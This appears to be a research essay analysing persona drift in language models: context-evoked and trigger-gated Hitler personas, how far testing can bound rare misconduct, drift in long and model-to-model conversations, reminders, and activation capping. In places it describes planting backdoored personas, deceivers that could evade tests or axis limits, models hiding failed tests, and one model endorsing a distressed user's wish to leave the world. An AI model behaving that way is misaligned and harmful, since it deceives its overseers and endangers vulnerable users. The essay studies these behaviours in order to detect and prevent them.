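In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether harmless-looking text in the context can bring out a broad harmful persona without any training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and first-person answers based on Hitler's biography, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. Each fact was harmless and didn't identify him on its own. The model then answered one of five questions about its identity, such as its name, or one of five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times for each number of facts in the context, and another model judged the answers.

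With about six facts in the context, Llama gave Hitler's identity as its own half the time, and with 15 it nearly always did. Its average score for harmless answers to the unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53, and with 32 facts it was 20 to 30. The rate at which GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler levelled off at around 90 per cent, but its score on the unrelated questions stayed at 70 to 80. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

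The share of Hitler answers follows an S-shaped curve that fits Bigelow and colleagues' equation well, so one can try to estimate the prior by extending the curve back to zero facts. Suppose the share is 50 per cent at six facts and 99 per cent at 15, reading "nearly always" as 99 per cent. A curve through those two points starts at about 4.5 per cent if the evidence grows in proportion to the number of facts, but at about 0.04 per cent if it grows with the square root of that number. A persona with the smaller weight would usually not appear in a hundred answers given with no facts in the context. The number of examples needed to evoke a persona therefore doesn't reveal its prior weight unless one also knows how much evidence each example supplies.

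Other results from the same experiments confirm that some personas are easier to evoke than others for reasons unrelated to a general weight on harmful characters. The Hitler persona was harder to evoke in GPT-4.1 than in Llama. But when the examples were based on the *Terminator* films and set in the year when the Terminator is a killer, 44 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were evil after a single example, compared with only about 30 per cent of Llama's after 32. Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names essentially did not change the persona, even with up to 90 in the context, though training on such bird names can change it. Berczi and colleagues conclude that, to change the persona, the context must point to a coherent character who is well represented in the pretraining text.

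It is also unclear whether the shift in context changes the persona or the assistant is only role-playing. A reader who tried a similar set-up with Llama got replies that described the questions as an attempt to piece together someone's profile. The researchers answered that they had seen the same thing, and that personas evoked by context alone are largely role-play. A helpful assistant that recognises a guessing game and joins in would give many of the same answers. The facts would then be weak evidence against the helpful persona, and the switch after six facts would be of little use for learning about hidden villainous personas.

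The training experiments support this reading. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler and then filled its context with answers from an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, the model gave Hitler's identity 71 per cent of the time, and the ordinary answers restored 68 per cent of the lost alignment. After five passes, the figures were 99 per cent and 14 per cent. A few passes over 90 facts thus produced a persona that resisted contrary text, while the default assistant, which came from far more post-training, gave way to a handful of facts in its context. This is much easier to explain if the assistant was willing to play a role than if the context had to override it.

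### A persona behind a trigger

Berczi and colleagues also built the kind of persona Nardo worried about most, one that appears only after a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question carried certain formatting tags and normally when it didn't. With the tags, it gave Hitler's identity 60 per cent of the time. They then added ordinary assistant answers to the context:

| Ordinary answers added to the context | Hitler answers when the tags are present |
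|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| With the tags | 0% |
| Without the tags | 72% |

Good conduct without the trigger did not reduce the persona's influence once the trigger appeared. The sum of log-odds predicts this for a persona that is active only when its trigger is present. Berczi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the untagged answers strengthened the gate. If these percentages rest on 100 answers each, as in their other tests, chance could explain the rise from 60 to 72 but not the fall to zero.

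The only turns worth keeping as evidence against such a persona are those in which the trigger occurred and the model still behaved well. But the researchers put this persona into the model deliberately, so the experiment can't show that ordinary post-training leaves such a persona in a model.

### Why an empty context may be safe

A developer can test an assistant's first reply with one short request, but testing its thousandth reply takes a conversation of a thousand turns. An emptied context is therefore close to the condition that developers can test most thoroughly. The questions that Berczi and colleagues asked with no facts in the context are a small test of this kind, and Llama's score of 92 shows that it behaves well on average with almost nothing in its context.

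An average can hide rare misconduct, but large numbers of tests limit how much. Suppose a developer collects a million first replies and finds no bad act. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance of a bad act in a first reply is then below about three in a million. For a persona that misbehaves at random on a fraction $r$ of turns, this caps its weight in the tested model at roughly $3/(10^6\, r)$:

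| How often the persona misbehaves | Highest weight consistent with the tests |
|---|---|
| Every second turn | 0.0006% |
| One turn in 20 | 0.006% |
| One turn in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Only after a trigger absent from the tests | No limit |

The tests give little evidence about the weight of a persona that rarely misbehaves, but they do limit the harm it can do on any one turn. If every harmful persona misbehaves at a fixed rate, clean turns in the window can only lower the chance of a bad act below what it was for a first reply, so a truncated conversation with a clean window is at least as safe as a new one. This guarantee fails if the persona waits for a late stage of the task, if the turns still in the window contain evidence of bad conduct, or if a late turn offers an opportunity to misbehave that the tests never did.

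An almost empty context can also bring out something other than the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a user's turn, it continued as though the request were part of a notebook file. In a normal chat, Claude Opus 4.5 once treated the single word "prompt" in curly brackets as part of a program and wrote more of the program. These replies are harmless and resemble the output of a pretrained model, but they show that the models still give some probability to continuations in which no assistant is speaking. Software that truncates a chat normally keeps the formatting, so truncation is unlikely to cause the first kind of failure.

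One commenter in the 2023 thread expected that the pull towards harmful characters either wasn't real or would mostly disappear as models trained on more conversations with helpful AI assistants. The internet contained few such conversations at the time, so a model had to draw on fiction to produce one. Given enough examples in which the assistant corrects small lapses and never turns bad, a model could learn that assistants are a separate class of character to which the conventions of human stories don't apply. The commenter noted that Bing's outbursts, which were now part of the public record, complicated this.

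Later evidence supports only part of the commenter's view. Along the direction that Lu and colleagues found, the assistant is near helpful professionals and far from most other characters, which fits that view. But the paperclip example shows that the model still fills in details from fiction about AI once something suggests a hidden motive. The assistant seems to have become a well-established character that stories can still influence.

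Microsoft's response to those outbursts was an early use of shorter context to improve behaviour. In February 2023 it limited the length of Bing's chats, which forced users to start again with an empty conversation and the same system prompt. This remedy makes sense only if the post-trained model's prior, given its system prompt, was better than the state long chats led to. If harmful personas had dominated the prior, more frequent restarts would have made the behaviour worse. But the limit also removed the long run of user provocations that preceded some of the outbursts, so we can't tell from it whether the prior or the provocation mattered more. A restart also clears everything, including the bot's own hostile replies, whereas a sliding window can drop the polite opening of a chat and leave the later hostile exchanges in context.

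### Changing the prior before post-training

If post-training can't lower the weight of a persona that behaves perfectly throughout it, developers can still try to lower that weight earlier, in the pretrained model's prior. Readers of Nardo's post suggested removing fiction from the training data, or having a model find and rewrite stories in which a good character turns out to be bad. Marks and colleagues prefer adding text to removing it. They propose writing stories in which AIs behave admirably and either mixing them into the pretraining data or training on them in a separate phase before post-training, which Anthropic has already done.

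They give special importance to traits that characters in existing fiction rarely have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or with having no lasting memory. Comfort with having no lasting memory is relevant to truncation. A model that has read mostly about machines with something to hide might take a gap in its own record as the start of a similar story, whereas one that has read better examples could treat the gap as a normal part of an assistant's work. They describe no experiment that tests this.

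Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by increasing the share of pretraining text that describes AI systems behaving badly, or behaving well, and then post-training the models. The assistant behaved worse after more descriptions of bad behaviour and better after more descriptions of good behaviour. Post-training therefore does not erase the pretrained model's prior, and $L_{\text{pre}}$ still affects the finished assistant. This supports Nardo's view that the characters in the training text matter after RLHF, and gives developers a way to change them. However, the result covers only behaviour that tests can observe. A patient deceiver would pass the same tests, so its weight could have risen or fallen without affecting the scores.

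## What experiments on long conversations show

If post-training puts most of the probability on a good assistant persona, a model should still behave like that assistant after its earlier good conduct is lost from the context. In some experiments, however, models behaved less like the assistant as the conversation went on. In others, they gave up a character that the system prompt had assigned and behaved more like the assistant. Both changes count as persona drift, but they may have different causes.

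### Two explanations of drift

Let $L_t$ be the log-odds, after turn $t$, in favour of the persona that the model showed at the start:

$$L_t = L_0 + \sum_{s=0}^{t} w_{t,s}\, e_s$$

Here $L_0$ comes from the post-trained model's prior without a system prompt, $e_0$ is the evidence in the system prompt, and $e_s$ is the evidence in turn $s$. The weight $w_{t,s}$, between 0 and 1, is how much of that evidence still counts at turn $t$. The starting persona can weaken because the weights on earlier evidence shrink or because the new evidence is negative. In the table, "default" means the persona the post-trained model favours without a special prompt.

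| | Good evidence is being lost | Contrary evidence is arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Drift depends mainly on | The length of the conversation | The topic and the user's conduct |
| Neutral text causes drift | Yes | No |
| Direction of drift | Towards the default | Wherever the new text points, possibly away from the default |

If the starting persona is the default assistant, even losing all the evidence leaves $L_t$ at $L_0$, which still favours the assistant. Drift away from the default is therefore strong evidence against the first explanation, unless the prior itself becomes flatter.

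Drift towards the default assistant persona is harder to interpret, because ordinary text can also cause it. An assistant is more likely than a vampire to give a plain answer to a question about tax, so each such answer from a model playing a vampire adds a little evidence against the vampire persona.

### Assigned characters fade

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." For each round, the researchers then replaced the user's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. For the French prompt, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

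Across 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B chat, the tested copy followed its prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. Forgetting its own prompt would have returned it to its default behaviour, so this second change is better explained by contrary evidence in the partner's messages.

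As a check, they left the partner's prompt empty, and they report that this ruled out the partner's instruction as the source of the drift. But the partner's text still wasn't neutral, because a chatbot without a prompt writes ordinary English chatbot prose, and each such message makes a French reply a little less natural.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay caused the drift. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution would instead lower the share with every new token, whoever wrote it. They acknowledge showing only that the decay and the drift occur together.

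The researchers also tried increasing the model's attention to the system prompt as it wrote. This balanced prompt-following and general performance better than repeating the prompt before each user message. But extra attention to the prompt would also help if contrary text in the conversation caused the drift, so this result doesn't show what the cause was.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested seven newer models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some dialogues an interviewer asked the character about itself, and in others the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and added test questions at each.

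No dialogue exceeded its model's context window, so truncation can't explain the results. The longest dialogue used about 110,000 of 262,000 available tokens, and the one closest to its limit used 96,000 of 131,000. In the fuller windows, however, the prompt was in a position where some models use text poorly.

The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model without a character. The number of word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the ordinary assistant's fell by 41 per cent. At the start, models playing characters were more likely than the ordinary assistant to answer harmful requests, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about killing someone painfully when it came first, but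 refused it after 102 rounds.

The direction of this change supports the explanation that evidence about the persona was lost. The fading of the character in the interviews also supports it. Nearly every question invited the model to speak in character, so the character should have grown stronger if the model had given full weight to its own earlier answers. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the character description until the model's strong prior outweighs it.

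The characters faded faster in the dialogues with ordinary requests, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. Those requests led the models to write more text in the assistant's usual manner, which is evidence against the character. Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was significant even in the largest.

Some measures got worse for reasons that have little to do with persona. In the dialogues with ordinary requests, the quality of answers to general instructions rose and then declined, and the decline also appeared in models without a character. A lower score late in a conversation therefore isn't enough to show drift, and the study is informative because it also tests the same model without a character.

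### Topic moves the default assistant

Conversations without an assigned character give a cleaner test because the default assistant doesn't depend on a special prompt that the model could stop using. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift along the direction in a model's internal states that tracks how closely it resembles an AI assistant. To find this direction, they had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and also as itself. They averaged the internal states for each role, then subtracted the mean across roles from the model's state when answering as itself.

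They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. A more capable model played the user, and the tested model had no system prompt. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of three models played the user.

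This result favours contrary evidence as the explanation for the drift, for two reasons. Conversations with the same turn limit drifted by very different amounts depending on their subject, and the large drifts were away from the default. The messages that preceded low positions on the axis included emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end.

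Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. If that is right, the model's earlier conduct has little effect on how it behaves next.

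The numbers don't establish this, however. Messages in one conversation usually share a subject, so the latest message also indicates what most of the earlier ones were about. If the subject stays the same, successive positions will be similar, and much of the difference between them will be noise that can't be predicted from any message. To find out how much the earlier turns matter, one would have to change them and keep the latest message the same.

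The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but it doesn't identify the character the model has moved towards, which isn't always harmful. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues had the model play a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The further the model was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

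Models' opinions also change with what they read. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compared models' stated views, and the actions they chose in related tasks, before and after four activities. The first two concerned moral dilemmas and safety questions, and the last two concerned political issues. The table shows how often the view or the action changed.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, stated view | Claude Sonnet 4, action |
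|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten rounds of persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading a long text | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Researching a topic | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

After reading, the models' stated views moved towards the politics of the text, even when it was conservative and the models had mostly rejected those positions at first. We would expect this if the text acted as contrary evidence, whereas forgetting would not make the shift depend on the text's politics. Opinions are only a small part of a persona, though, and a model does not become harmful by changing its stated view on gun control.

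With conservative books, the shift also generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. But a longer political text contains more political evidence, so drift can grow with length even if no earlier information is lost. The study used an empty context as its baseline, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the extra tokens. ContextEcho could separate content from length because it compared real coding sessions with meaningless filler, and the sessions changed most models' answers more than the filler did.

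### When models talk to each other

When two models talk without a person, all the new evidence comes from their own replies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, and removed the differences due to topic.

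When copies of a model debated each other, the debates began in a region shared across models, but each model's debates tended to end in their own region. Ko and Geiping call these final regions attractors. The models also separated when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs of the same debate ended in similar places.

One of their statistics is weaker evidence than it seems. For models A and B, they take the average squared distance between A's endpoints and B's, which equals

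$$W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $W$ is the spread of a model's endpoints around their mean $\mu$. They divide this by $W(A)$ and treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can never be below 1, and two models with the same mean and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The diverging paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that the attractors exist.

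Either explanation could account for the separation between models. As the shared instructions lose influence, each model's own habits may emerge. Or each reply may add evidence for a certain manner, which the next reply continues. The debates between different models help distinguish these explanations, because if the instructions' loss of influence were the only cause, each model would end in its own region whoever its partner was.

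A model's partner strongly affected where it ended up. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's endpoint moved towards its partner's, where 0 means it stayed at its own usual endpoint and 1 means it reached its partner's. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Models paired with Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does. The partner's influence favours contrary evidence as the explanation, although the endpoints also moved a long way in directions that the partner's usual endpoint doesn't account for.

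A model's own text can reinforce a harmless manner as easily as a harmful one. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. But reinforcement doesn't always continue indefinitely. In the discussions without assigned sides, each model's opinions settled at a certain level instead of growing more extreme.

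### What reminders restore

If a model drifts because it has stopped using evidence about its persona, repeating that evidence should reduce the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the symptoms visible in those turns on a scale from 0 to 54.

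The researchers added a generic reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt to some conversations and repeated the full persona description in others. They did this either on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved by more than about four points. In a fifth version, another model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had changed. Each added text was visible only for the student's next reply.

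The average ratings started between 26 and 28. The last column shows how much each method slowed the decline after the second rating, when the additions could first take effect.

| Text added | When | Final rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Generic reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Generic reminder | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
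| Full description | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviours | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

The timing of reminders made no significant difference overall. Waiting for drift didn't reduce the number of reminders either, because the ratings crossed the threshold so often that these conversations usually received at least as many as the scheduled ones.

The generic reminder contains almost no information about the student, so it can work only because the system prompt is still in the context and the model had been underusing it. This is the experiment's best evidence that the model underuses available text. If software had deleted the description, the reminder would be useless, and only the full description could restore the missing evidence.

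Restoring the full description shortly before some of the rated replies still left the ratings at about half their starting level by the end. Part of the shortfall comes from the measurement, because the restored text was in context for only one of the student's two replies in each rated segment. Leins and colleagues suggest another reason, that a model may retain a persona and still fail to express it in a particular situation. An instruction to fidget or interrupt gives the model a specific way to express the persona.

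That instruction had a large effect, but it may have improved the score more than the portrayal, because it targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges then rated. It also combined recent context, measured ratings and the help of another model, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Some of the decline may be normal for such a conversation rather than a sign that the model was losing the student persona. A student who has already told a friend about the forgotten homework has little reason to bring it up again, and the judges saw only the latest four turns.

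A reminder can also succeed when nothing has been lost, because a fresh instruction can outweigh user messages that have pushed the model towards a different character. Success therefore shows that the model can still produce the behaviour, but not why it had stopped. ContextEcho's reminder, which stayed in the transcript, had a lasting effect. In the ADHD conversations, where the software removed each addition after one reply, the ratings fell by about five points on average in segments without a reminder and hardly changed in segments with one.

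### Limiting the internal state

Lu and colleagues tried a remedy that adds no text. At certain layers, they prevented the model's internal state from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. If $h$ is the state, $v$ the direction of the axis and $\tau$ the chosen limit, the software replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The product $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the state's position on the axis. The formula changes nothing when the position is above $\tau$ and adds back the difference when it is below. The method, called activation capping, sets $\tau$ close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply.

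Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that told the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Scores on four tests of general ability and emotional intelligence hardly changed. Lu and colleagues also replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone badly, this time with capping. In one of the original conversations, Llama had eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

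The replays show that position on the axis affects behaviour, not just that the two are correlated. They don't show why the position had changed, because a limit works the same way whether the model lost evidence or received contrary evidence. The limit may also miss the persona that matters most here, a deceiver posing as an assistant. Lu and colleagues built the axis from characters who played their roles openly, so a deceiver might stay above the limit until it acted.

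Ordinary requests can also restore the assistant persona. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to act as a broker of information for insider trading, and it began to give unethical advice. The user then asked for several everyday explanations, and Qwen's state returned to the assistant's range. When the next harmful request came, about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs. The explanations may have given Qwen evidence for the assistant persona, or the opening instruction may have lost influence as the conversation grew longer.

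### An experiment to separate the explanations

Changing the early text while keeping the later text fixed would help distinguish these possibilities. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* includes a similar test, in which the researchers replaced the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each question with a note that the content had been redacted, and left the rest of the reading in place. If those sentences had caused the change of view, hiding them should have reduced it.

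Hiding sentences did not change the results in a consistent direction. With 200 sentences hidden, DeepSeek V3.1 changed its views less often after conservative texts but more often after progressive ones. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of the texts matters more than the facts about each topic. But each figure covers only three texts and ten questions, so a single changed answer moves it by about three percentage points. The remaining sentences may also have expressed the same outlook as the hidden ones.

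A more direct experiment would compare three conversations that end with the same 20 turns. The first would open with a long record of good conduct, and the second with neutral filler of the same length. The third would contain only the 20 turns, which is what truncation would leave. Those turns would match word for word, including the assistant's replies, so that only the earlier part could cause a difference. Researchers would run the experiment once with neutral late turns and once with late turns that favour a harmful persona.

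Suppose the good record supplies 5 nats in favour of the good persona, and the filler none. Suppose also that forgetting, where it occurs, multiplies old evidence by 0.88 at each turn, and that each contrary turn supplies 0.2 nats against the good persona. After the 20 late turns, the log-odds would differ from the prior by these amounts:

| What happens during the late turns | Good record first | Filler first | Nothing first |
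|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgets and the turns are neutral | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The model remembers and the turns are contrary | +1.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| The model forgets and the turns are contrary | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The gap between the first two columns measures how much the good record still affects the model. Whatever the late turns contain, the gap is 5 nats if the model retains all the evidence and 0.4 nats if it doesn't. The drop in the filler column shows the effect of the contrary turns. Any difference between adding filler and adding nothing would come from length alone, which is assumed to have no effect in this table.

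Researchers should measure both behaviour and internal state. They could measure behaviour by again counting how often the model hides a failed test in copies of the conversation, as ContextEcho did. They could measure internal state with the Assistant Axis or a measure trained to recognise the particular persona. If the good record changed the internal state but not the behaviour, the model would have kept the evidence without acting on it.

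To know how much the record should count, researchers could also state in the prompt that the assistant's replies come from one of two equally likely clerks. One always reports figures correctly, and the other inflates one figure in twenty. A hundred correct reports then provide 5.1 nats of evidence for the honest clerk, or odds of about 170 to 1. Researchers could compare the model's predictions with this figure as the reports moved further back in the conversation.

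Experiments on rare misconduct would need many conversations. To distinguish a 1 per cent rate of bad acts from a 2 per cent rate, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 in each condition. They would also have to choose a harmful persona that would be less likely than a harmless one to produce a record of good behaviour. This rules out a persona that behaves perfectly until a trigger appears.
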